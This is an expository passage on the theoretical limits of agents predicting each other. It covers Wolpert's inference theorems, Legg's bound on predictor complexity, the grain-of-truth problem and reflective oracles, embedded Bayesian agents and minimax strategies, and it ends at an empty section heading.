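A second computer might be able to answer the question that the first cannot, but it will fail on some other question. Wolpert also considers a supervisor that passes each question to whichever computer can handle it. This does not help, because the supervisor and its computers together form one device with one final answer. Putting the correct answer in the computer's memory beforehand does not help either. If the memory contains a correct note that reads "your answer will be yes", then the right reply to "Will your answer be no?" is no, which would make the note false.

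Some forecasts can still allow for their own effects. Wolpert criticises earlier writers for denying this, since control engineers routinely design systems that do so. Suppose a museum forecasts *n* visitors, some people stay away to avoid the crowd, and 900 − *n*/2 turn up. A forecast of 600 will be exactly right. The computer's question has no such solution, because giving either of its two possible answers makes that answer false.

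### Alice and Bob

Wolpert's second theorem concerns two devices. He calls them *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Two computers in separate rooms are distinguishable if their operators choose questions independently. A computer is not distinguishable from itself, because it cannot have two different setups at once.

No two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are distinguishable and each can infer the other's answer. Alice then has a setup that guarantees the right reply to "Is Bob's answer yes?", so with this setup she always gives the same answer as Bob. Bob has a setup that guarantees the right reply to "Is Alice's answer no?", so with this setup he always gives the opposite answer to Alice. Since they are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some possible history. In that history their answers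 would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

The two of them are in effect playing matching pennies with answers instead of coins. They clash only when they face different questions:

| Alice has to answer | Bob has to answer | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer yes? | Both if their answers match, otherwise neither |
| Is Bob's answer yes? | Is Alice's answer no? | Exactly one of them |
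| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer yes? | Exactly one of them |
| Is Bob's answer no? | Is Alice's answer no? | Both if their answers differ, otherwise neither |

Extra computing power makes no difference because the proof depends only on the two answers, not on how Alice and Bob reach them. The contradiction would remain even if Alice could think for a million years or owned a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can. The proof also does not rely on chaos, quantum physics or the speed of light.

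A guarantee that Alice and Bob can predict each other has to cover every history that the laws of physics allow, so it fails even in a deterministic universe. Only one pair of setups actually occurs in such a universe, and that pair might not clash, but with different starting conditions Alice and Bob would have faced the clashing questions.

If every two devices in a group are distinguishable, at most one can infer all the others, because two that could would also infer each other, which is impossible. Wolpert jokes that this result, together with a related one, could be called a "monotheism theorem". However, devices can sometimes infer one another in a circle. Suppose Alice is asked about Bob's answer, Bob about Carol's, and Carol about Alice's. Each question is either "Is the answer yes?" or "Is the answer no?", and the number of "no" questions is always even. All three can then be right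 every time. Any two of them can face any pair of questions, but that pair determines the third question. If all three questions can vary freely, no such circle is possible.

The theorem also implies that two distinguishable devices cannot control each other, because control in Wolpert's sense includes inference. He defines controlling a variable as forcing it to take a chosen value and correctly concluding what that value is.

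In Wolpert's theory, the concept closest to fully modelling another agent is *strong inference*. One device strongly infers another if it can put the other into any setup and correctly answer either question about what the other then concludes. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose Alice and Bob could. Let *a* be any setup Alice can have. Bob then has a setup *b* that puts Alice into *a* and makes his answer the opposite of hers. Alice, in turn, has a setup that puts Bob into *b* and makes her answer the same as his. If Alice uses that setup, their answers again have to be both the same and different.

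### When one side can still predict

The theorem allows one-way prediction. If Bob has to answer at noon and Alice can wait until one o'clock, she can hear his answer first and get every question about it right. A superintelligence might predict a much weaker program just as reliably by running an exact copy of it in advance.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that the more intelligent device will be the one that predicts the other. Suppose someone connects a lamp to a superintelligence's output, with a switch that makes the lamp show either the same answer or the opposite one. This simple circuit infers the superintelligence perfectly. If the person can set the switch either way whatever question the superintelligence faces, the two devices are distinguishable and the superintelligence cannot infer the lamp. It could predict the lamp only by keeping its prediction out of the circuit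 until the lamp had lit. Secrecy can therefore matter more than intelligence, because even simple agents can use a superintelligence's published forecasts to make those forecasts wrong.

The theorem also does not apply when the devices are not independent. If a quizmaster always gives Alice and Bob the same form of question, the clashing rows of the table never occur, and both can be right every time. They can give matching answers when the question is "Is the other's answer yes?" and opposite answers when it is "Is the other's answer no?" Two copies of a superintelligence could likewise agree to ask only compatible questions about each other. A rival that gains by being unpredictable has no reason to agree to this.

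### What happens when errors are allowed

A superintelligence could do very well with forecasts that are right 99 per cent of the time. Wolpert therefore extends the theory by giving each history a probability. For each question, he subtracts the device's chance of being wrong from its chance of being right, using its best setup. The average over all questions is the device's accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect device and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

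Under this measure, distinguishability alone no longer prevents mutual prediction. Suppose Alice and Bob both face the question "Is the other's answer yes?" in 94 per cent of histories, and each of the other three combinations in the table occurs in 2 per cent. They give the same answer in the common case and opposite answers in the rest. Each is then right about 98 per cent of the time when asked whether the other's answer is yes, and always right when asked whether it is no. By making the three rare combinations rarer, we can bring both devices arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

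The limit applies again if two fair, independent coins decide which questions Alice and Bob face. Wolpert proves that the product of their accuracies is then at most ¼. As the table shows, their questions clash half the time, and exactly one of them is right. The other half of the time, both can be right, so on average at most 1.5 of their two answers are correct. Alice and Bob can each be right 75 per cent of the time, which gives them both an accuracy of ½, or Alice can always be right while Bob does no better than chance.

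This bound assumes that the coins are fair. Wolpert's general formula allows both devices an accuracy of 0.99 if each independently faces the less common question one time in a hundred. The limit on accuracy therefore depends on how often one agent tries to match the other while the other tries to do the opposite. This happens constantly between rivals but seldom between two drivers who both want to avoid a collision, so Wolpert's theorems give no reason to think that friendly agents will find each other hard to predict.

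### How complex a good predictor must be

Wolpert's theorems do not show how large or complicated a predictor has to be. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first published in 2006) proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it *learns* the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The result holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, time and memory.

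His proof begins by constructing a sequence that defeats a given predictor. At each step, a program runs the predictor and outputs the digit it did not guess, so the predictor is always wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than *n*. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least *n*, give or take a fixed amount.

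Randomising the guesses does not help, because the program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one. The predictor then does no better than chance. But a predictor does not have to be much more complex than the sequences it learns. Legg shows that a predictor of complexity roughly *n* + 2 log₂ *n* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. For sequences that take up to a million digits to specify, that is about a million and forty digits, plus a fixed amount.

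A superintelligence could therefore, in principle, eventually learn any fixed pattern of behaviour much simpler than itself, but it has no such guarantee against an equal. A rival that stole a copy of its prediction program could run the program and do the opposite of what it predicted. The rival would need about as much computing power as the superintelligence uses for its predictions, since reversing a digit takes almost no computation. A much weaker rival might be unable to run the program fast enough.

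The result concerns the worst case, and some very complex sequences are easy to learn. A sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever is complex by Legg's measure, but a program that always guesses 0 will learn it. A complicated rival may also behave in simple ways. But even if the superintelligence eventually learns to predict a rival, this may take a very long time, and it may never know that it has made its last mistake. A rival that learns from the superintelligence's behaviour is also harder to predict than a fixed sequence.

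### A model smaller than the world

An agent inside the world also has to fit its model of the world into its own memory. Suppose it has 1,000 bits of memory, and everything outside it could be in any of 2²⁰⁰⁰ states. The memory has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so the agent has to represent many different worlds identically. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an embedded agent cannot store an accurate and detailed model of its world. A complete model would also have to include the agent itself, while taking up only part of the agent, because the rest has to do the thinking.

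Demski and Garrabrant themselves qualify this point by noting that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe, if both have short descriptions, and still be able to work out their consequences only roughly. The agent would then be limited by computing power rather than storage.

Both shortages matter when the other agent is a peer. An exact snapshot of a mind with as much memory as your own would fill your memory and leave no room to run it. You would have to use a simplified model, which works only if the details it leaves out don't affect the other agent's choices. You may need the full model to tell which details do.

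Simulation also fails when both sides use it. If Alice predicts Bob by running his program, and his program predicts Alice by running hers, neither calculation finishes unless one of them stops and guesses. If Bob stops after ten rounds and Alice can run eleven, she may be able to predict him, but he cannot predict her in the same way.

Two agents may not even be able to ask all the relevant questions about each other. Wolpert considers devices that keep track of which question they are answering. If Alice has ten possible yes-or-no questions, she could end up with any of twenty combinations of question and answer, and Bob needs twenty questions to ask about each of them. Bob then has forty combinations, so Alice needs forty questions, but she has only ten. If both have finitely many questions, at least one of them cannot ask about every combination the other could end up with. Unlike the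 theorem about mutual inference, this holds even if the devices are not distinguishable.

### Predicting results without actions

Even so, an agent can often predict the outcome of another agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. Under the Elo rating system that chess federations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent of the available points, so a spectator can be fairly confident about the result. But if the spectator could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion.

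This combination of confidence about the result and uncertainty about the actions is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It arises because anyone who could always predict a stronger player's next move could play that move and be just as strong. You can predict a chess program's moves by running the same program on a second computer, but then you and the computer together are as strong as the program.

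Demski and Garrabrant study the same situation in agents that plan to become more intelligent. They use the term *Vingean reflection* for trusting your future self to apply its intelligence to your goals when you cannot predict exactly what it will do. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not every step, and trusts their future self to work out the rest.

The method depends on knowing what the other agent wants. A mother playing chess against her small son may be a much better player and still lose on purpose. A rival superintelligence may have good reason to hide its aims, and then the spectator would be unable to predict the result with confidence or foresee the moves.

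A superintelligence that can predict a peer's results but not its actions may lose nothing if its own decision depends only on the result. Suppose it knows that a peer is determined to have a power station running by spring and is capable of building one. It can sign a contract for the electricity now, whatever design the peer chooses. But this kind of forecast covers only what the peer is trying to achieve. The peer will build a station that works, but if it does not care about a river that the superintelligence needs, it might drain that river.

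The loss is larger in a conflict. Suppose a peer will attack one of two data centres, and the superintelligence can defend only one. If it defends the wrong one, it loses 10. If it could predict the peer's choice, it would lose nothing. If it knows only that the peer will choose well, it can do no better than toss a coin in private, and its expected loss is 5. If it could instead protect both centres by giving up 2, it would lose only that 2 from being unable to predict the attack.

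Even a forecast of the result may be of little use against an equal. The chess spectator can be confident because one player is much stronger than the other. When two players have the same rating, the Elo formula gives only an expected score of half the points for each. A superintelligence can likewise expect a peer to succeed against nature or against people, because the peer is much stronger. But if the two want the same territory, the superintelligence cannot work out which of them will get it just from knowing that the peer is very good at getting what it wants.

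## Learning to predict agents that are learning too

A superintelligence that cannot calculate in advance what a peer will do might still learn to predict it from experience. Wolpert's theorems rule out only a guarantee that two agents will predict each other, and people often predict one another fairly well after knowing each other for a few years. But the peer will be learning too, and what it learns about the superintelligence will change how it behaves. Whether both can learn to predict each other depends largely on what each considers possible before they meet.

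### Bayesian learning

A *Bayesian* learner starts with a *prior* probability for each strategy the other agent might be using. After each move by that agent, the learner multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability of that move under the strategy, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a player of matching pennies thinks the rival either always shows heads (probability 0.5), alternates starting with heads (0.3), or tosses a fair coin (0.2). The rival shows heads and then tails, which rules out "always heads". An alternating rival was certain to make those two moves, and a coin had a one-in-four chance of producing them. Multiplying these chances by the original probabilities gives 0.3 for alternating and 0.05 for the coin, which rescale to about 0.86 and 0.14.

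Now suppose the rival really repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails. After four rounds the player has ruled out every hypothesis except the coin, and it remains certain forever that the rival is tossing one. Any spectator would soon notice the pattern, but the player never will, because it gave the pattern a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If the player had given the pattern even one chance in a million, its probability would have risen to about 84 per cent after twenty rounds and to near certainty after forty.

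A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the other agent's real strategy a probability above zero. No prior can do this for every possible strategy. The strategies that ignore the rival and play a fixed endless sequence of heads and tails are already as numerous as the real numbers between 0 and 1. A prior can give positive probability only to as many strategies as would fit in an endless numbered list, so it must give almost all of them zero probability.

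### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to change.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can arrive at a Nash equilibrium by themselves. The players repeat the same game indefinitely. Each sees everyone's past moves and knows its own payoffs, but need not know anyone else's. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, and each always makes the best reply to its current beliefs, their forecasts of future play become accurate. For any ε > 0, there almost certainly comes a time after which they play very nearly as they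 would in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The conditions hold, for example, in a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, the two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A patient player who is sure that the other will defect from round ten does best to defect from round nine. This reply is one of the strategies that both players consider possible, as is the best reply to any other mixture of these strategies. The players therefore end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

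This arrangement is fragile. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if players add tit for tat to the class of strategies they consider possible, their best replies no longer belong to that class. They call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, and two agents learning about each other cannot both be the more powerful one. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class.

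### When the best reply falls outside the class

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how a natural choice of class of hypotheses fails in repeated matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and begins by regarding every bias as equally likely. If the rival has shown *h* heads in *n* rounds, the estimated chance of heads on the next is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is above ½ exactly when the rival has shown more heads than tails, so the matcher shows whichever side the rival has shown more often, and the mismatcher shows whichever side the matcher has shown less often. Neither player is tossing a coin, so both players' beliefs are false.

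If both show heads whenever the counts are tied, the matcher shows heads three times, tails seven times, heads eleven times, and so on in ever longer runs. The mismatcher shows heads once, tails five times, then heads nine times. After ten rounds, the mismatcher has shown five heads and five tails, so the matcher puts the chance of heads at exactly ½, although the mismatcher is certain to show heads next. Neither player has learned to predict the other, but each shows heads about half the time in the long run, so a spectator who saw only the totals might conclude that they had reached equilibrium.

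Adding the missing strategies to the class does not solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. Once the mismatcher allows for the matcher's real strategy, her beliefs change, and so does her best reply. The matcher then has to add her new strategy to his own class, which changes his best reply, so her class is again missing his strategy. The players need a class that already contains every best reply to the strategies in it.

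The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this is very hard to achieve. His result applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and in which the best payoff that a player can guarantee with a fixed action is lower than the payoff to which an opponent can hold it down. Matching pennies qualifies, because a fixed side guarantees nothing while a fair coin guarantees an average of ½. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate the result as four conditions that no class of strategies can satisfy together:

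- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply within the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly why they conflict. Suppose the matcher's best reply to his beliefs is a deterministic strategy. If the class allows him that strategy, it also allows the mismatcher the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If she plays it, he loses every round. But he is supposed to learn to predict any strategy in the class, and once he had learned to predict hers, he would do better by matching it. His original strategy therefore cannot have been his best reply.

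### When nobody is exactly indifferent

Nachbar's conditions concern the class of strategies, while Foster and Young's theorem makes assumptions about payoffs and none about what the players initially believe or how they update those beliefs. In Foster and Young's version of matching pennies, the prize depends on which sides the coins show. One outcome wins an ice cream and another a milkshake, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

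For both players to predict well, at least one must randomise, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both options are exactly equally good.

Suppose a match on heads is worth *a* to the matcher, a match on tails is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth nothing. He is indifferent between heads and tails only if he puts the chance that his opponent plays heads at exactly 1/(1 + *a*). After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible records of play, so his learning rule can give at most that many forecasts. If *a* is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts equals 1/(1 + *a*) is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds. So he almost certainly never randomises, and in any given round at least one player is making a bad forecast.

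This simple argument works for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young prove the result for players with any degree of patience, as long as they discount later payoffs. They assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, apart from the small random differences in payoffs, and that every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions. They also assume that the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's visible actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

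Perfect rationality is a demanding assumption here, because a perfectly rational player cannot toss a coin when heads is better by even a billionth of a penny. The argument would not apply to a player willing to lose that billionth, who could randomise but would still need some way to find the right odds. The theorem also depends on private payoffs. In ordinary matching pennies, where both players know the stakes and the single equilibrium, each can correctly expect the other to toss a fair coin.

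### Reflective oracles

The proposed solution to the grain of truth problem uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device from computer science that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", and the program may consult the same oracle while it runs. The oracle avoids the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other.

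The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may give either answer and may choose at random. If a program runs forever without producing an output, the oracle treats it as though it had produced one, with odds that stay the same in all the oracle's answers.

The oracle avoids contradiction because it can randomise. Suppose a program asks the oracle "Am I more likely to output 1 than 0?" and then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The true probability is then exactly ½, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer this question at random.

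In matching pennies, each player can use the oracle to estimate the probability that the rival's program will show heads, narrowing it down by trying different values of *p*. Ten questions are enough to locate the probability to within about a thousandth. Each player then writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ if heads is the better choice, less than ½ if tails is better, and exactly ½ if they are equally good. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

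Suppose the oracle's answers made the matcher show heads more than half the time. The mismatcher would then do strictly better with tails, so the oracle's answers would have to make her show tails every time. Tails would then be strictly better for the matcher too, so the answers would have to make him show tails every time, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that he shows heads less than half the time leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore be indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's answers must make each of them show heads half the time.

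The regress stops because neither player runs the other's program. Each gives the oracle a description of that program, and the oracle's answers to all possible questions are already consistent with one another. The oracle is in effect an infinite table of answers, and the hard mathematical step is proving that a consistent table exists.

### What the solution covers

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to construct a class that contains every strategy an ordinary computer program can carry out, including programs that use random numbers. The class also contains the strategies of programs that consult the oracle, including the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the whole class. All these programs can be put in one numbered list, so a prior can give each a positive probability, or grain of truth, for instance by giving more weight to shorter programs. Two equally powerful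 learners can then each consider the other possible, which Bayesian learners could previously do only in small examples such as the prisoner's dilemma above.

The solution is consistent with both impossibility theorems. Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's does not apply because the solution violates its condition on deterministic strategies. In round *t*, one randomised strategy in the class queries the oracle about the *t*-th program in the list and does the opposite of the reply. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears in that list, so in at least one round it picks an action that the randomised strategy never takes.

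Foster and Young's theorem does not apply to this result because the class covers only games that a program can describe, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range almost never has a finite description. The oracle can also adjust how it completes programs that never finish, which can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The restriction on payoffs seems minor, since any payoff stored in a real machine has a finite description. It is much less clear what in the real world would adjust forecasts so precisely.

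The 2016 paper claimed without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to the new class, and it said that every player had to know that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove the claim and show that this knowledge is unnecessary. They also extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs, and so to games with more than two actions. In matching pennies, their Bayesian players eventually choose each action with close to equal probability if they care little about later rounds, even though a Bayesian player never has a reason of its own to randomise.

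### When the game itself is unknown

The players in Kalai and Lehrer's model know what game they are playing. A superintelligence that met a stranger might not know what the stranger could do to it, or even that another agent was there. Leike and colleagues show that when the environment is unknown, a grain of truth does not guarantee that a Bayesian agent will eventually act optimally.

In their example, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its routine if the other kept to its own. But each began with a *dogmatic* prior, which made it almost certain that it would never win again if it departed from its routine. Neither tests this belief, so neither discovers that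 it is false. They never reach an equilibrium, even though both give the true situation some probability and respond optimally to what they believe.

*Thompson sampling* is a way out of this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, each with a chance equal to its current probability, and acts for a while as though that hypothesis were certainly true, instead of weighing up all of them. Then it updates its beliefs and picks again. How long it sticks with each hypothesis depends on how much it values the future. For example, if it values each step at 99 per cent of the one before, the first 69 steps account for half the value of its future, and the first 459 account for 99 per cent.

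If a Bayesian mismatcher is 99.9 per cent sure that changing its routine would be ruinous, it never changes it. About once in every thousand draws, a mismatcher with the same belief that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis on which change is harmless, tries something different, and finds that it survives. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over their class, the probability that a given agent is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1, in any game that a program can describe. The agents do not need to know at the start that the others exist.

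If the mismatcher's fear had been justified, however, that same draw would have ruined it. The theorem would still hold, but this offers little comfort, because the theorem only compares what the agent can expect from now on with the best that anyone could do from the same position. An agent that has already lost everything can do no better whatever it chooses, so it counts as playing optimally.

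### Treating your own choice as evidence

All these players treat their own choices as separate from what they are predicting. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded Bayesian agents*, which drop this separation. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent can therefore learn about others from its own actions. For example, if two AIs run copies of the same underlying model and one is about to cooperate, that is evidence that the other will too.

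Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from earlier is played once, and an agent believes there is a probability *r* that the other will make the same choice as it does. If it cooperates, its expected payoff is 3*r*. If it defects, its expected payoff is *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better whenever *r* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Against an exact copy in the same situation, *r* is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

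The usual objection to cooperating with a copy is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Whatever the copy does, the agent does better by defecting, so a *causal* decision theorist defects. An *evidential* decision theorist makes the choice that would be the best news about the world, and so cooperates. The mathematics does not resolve this old dispute, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that reason evidentially come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are only under further conditions.

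To satisfy the grain of truth condition, the paper introduces the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This idealised predictor can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and therefore universes whose agents are similar to each other. If each agent takes a billion bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents takes about two billion bits, while a universe with two copies of one agent takes only one billion plus an instruction to run the program twice.

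Evidence will eventually correct this presumption if it is wrong, but the presumption could be harmful early on. A rival that behaved just like the superintelligence until the stakes were high would look like a copy, and the superintelligence might cooperate just as the rival defected. The argument for cooperating is much stronger between AIs with a known common origin than between agents that merely behave alike. In principle, the argument holds even if the agents cannot communicate.

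### How much is solved

The grain of truth problem has a solution in principle. Equally powerful learners can hold consistent beliefs that include one another as possibilities, learn from experience, and end up near an equilibrium. They learn only the probabilities of each other's actions, so a rival that chooses by tossing a fair coin is no easier to beat. Getting a real system to do this raises two difficulties.

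No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually come as close as you like to the right one, but nobody can know in general when they are close enough. When calculating pi, by contrast, you can decide how many digits you need and stop when you have them.

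A simple example of a limit-computable question is whether a given program will ever finish. A procedure can run the program, answering "no" until it finishes and then switching to "yes". The answer will eventually be right, but if it is still "no" after a year, you cannot tell whether it is final. The procedure for the oracle is similar. It assigns rough answers to the first few questions, checks them by running the programs for a limited number of steps, then adds another question and refines the earlier answers. If it finds a contradiction, it goes back and tries different answers. Each answer changes only finitely many times, but a contradiction may turn up after any amount of work. A superintelligence with an enormous computer could run this procedure for longer than anyone else, but it still would not know whether the answer it was about to act on was final.

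The other difficulty is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can break ties differently. Two drivers on a narrow road who consulted different oracles could each get consistent answers and still collide. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify in the real world, though they suggest it might make sense for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Those are the cases in which prediction is easiest anyway. Rival superintelligences built in secret by different companies, let alone by different civilisations, would have no obvious reason to share an oracle. The assumption matters less if the other agent is an ordinary program that consults no oracle, because the class contains all such programs.

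### Learning takes time

These theorems all describe the long run, and how long that is depends mostly on the prior. Suppose a superintelligence considers only deterministic programs that its rival might be running, and always predicts whatever the programs with most of the weight predict. Each time it is wrong, it can discard programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight, so after *k* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵏ of the original weight is left. The rival's true program is never discarded, so if it had a prior probability of one in a million, the superintelligence makes at most 19 mistakes. Meulemans and colleagues cite a more general result of the same kind, in which the total loss from wrong predictions is at most proportional to the logarithm of the reciprocal of the truth's prior probability.

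This is encouraging when the rival is simple. A program of 1,000 bits might have a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which allows at most 1,000 mistakes. If two AIs trade a thousand times a second, the predictor could make all of those mistakes in one second. For a mind that takes a trillion bits to describe, the limit is a trillion mistakes. The predictor may make far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also places no limit on when the mistakes happen, and a clever rival would cause them when they do the most damage.

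An agent can forecast a peer perfectly for centuries and still be far from fully modelling it, because even unlimited experience teaches it only about situations that arise. Suppose a superintelligence thinks a peer is equally likely to respond to an attack with all-out war or with surrender. Both hypotheses predict peace as long as nobody attacks, so a thousand years of peace would leave the odds at 50:50. Leike and colleagues note that their agents, too, generally do not learn what would follow from actions they never take.

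The superintelligence could find out whether a peer would go to war by attacking it, but if the peer does, the superintelligence will learn this too late to use the knowledge. It might instead test the peer's reactions with small provocations. These are informative only if the peer treats small provocations like large ones, and a peer that knew it was being tested could react strongly to every small provocation without intending to fight a war.

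A single irreversible encounter gives agents no chance to learn to predict each other. Suppose two superintelligences discover each other, and each has an hour to decide whether to attack first. Neither has seen the other make a comparable decision. Each may have run millions of simulations of imaginary opponents, but these only shape its prior, because they are not evidence about this opponent. One might put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and the other at 60 per cent. Both could be perfect Bayesians with a grain of truth in their beliefs, and experience would eventually bring their estimates closer to the truth, but one of them might attack before then.

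## Acting without a reliable model of the other agent

An agent that can neither calculate what another will do nor wait to learn it can still consider its *security level*, the best average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This is often as much as an agent can reasonably hope for against outright enemies, but it can be far less than it could reasonably hope for when the agents share some interests.

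### Guarantees in pure conflict

Suppose the loser in matching pennies pays the winner a penny. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, he averages 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. One of these is negative unless *p* = ½, so a fair coin is again his best protection, and it guarantees him an average of zero. He can't guarantee more, because the rival can toss a fair coin too.

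The odds change when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth 9 and 3, and an attacker will empty the one he chooses if it is unguarded. If she guards the richer one with probability *p*, her expected loss is 9(1 − *p*) if he attacks it and 3*p* if he attacks the other. At *p* = ¾ she loses 2.25 on average either way. Likewise, if the attacker chooses the richer warehouse a quarter of the time, he expects to gain 2.25 whichever one she guards.

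That the two numbers agree is no accident. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* (1928) applies to any game with two players and finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If *u*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's average payoff when the players choose randomised strategies *p* and *q*, then

max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*).

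The common number is the *value* of the game. The first player can guarantee at least this much, and the second can hold the first to no more. Without randomisation, the amount the first player can guarantee may be less than the amount the second can hold them to. In matching pennies, a player who has to commit to a side first loses a penny to the one who chooses second. With randomisation, even a player who has to reveal the odds in advance loses nothing by it, as long as the resulting choice stays hidden. A superintelligence that knew the defender's odds perfectly would still take only 2.25 from her on average.

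The defender must know the game, though she needs no model of how the attacker thinks. If he can also tunnel into both warehouses at once, her guarantee no longer holds. She also gives up the chance to exploit a weak opponent, just as a player who flips a fair coin in matching pennies gains nothing from a rival who favours heads.

### When interests overlap

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. In a two-player version, your payoffs are as follows, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed:

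| | The other cooperates | The other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| You play safe | 3 | 3 |

Playing safe guarantees 3. Cooperating with probability *c* guarantees only 3(1 − *c*), so randomising does not help and the security level is 3. If both players play safe, each gets 3 instead of the 4 they could each have had by cooperating.

In matching pennies, it makes sense to plan for the worst case because the rival gains by causing it. In the stag hunt, your worst case is cooperating alone, and the other player loses 1 unit of payoff by defecting when you cooperate. A player who understood the game and trusted you to cooperate would never defect.

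To cooperate, each player has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts them. Cooperating is the better choice only if you think the other player will cooperate with a probability above ¾. Suppose Anna has no doubts about Ben's character, but believes that he is only 70 per cent sure of hers. She should expect him to play safe, so she should play safe as well. Both would prefer the stag, and even if they both know this, they can still end up with hares. An agreement might help if each believed that the other would keep it.

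Choosing the strategy with the best guarantee works even worse for the two drivers on a narrow road. Suppose each gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they collide. A driver who picks a side by tossing a coin passes safely half the time, whatever the other does, and no other strategy guarantees more. The calculation is the same as in matching pennies, but here, if both drivers toss coins, they collide on half their trips on average, when a convention of keeping left would prevent every collision.

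### Using partial knowledge

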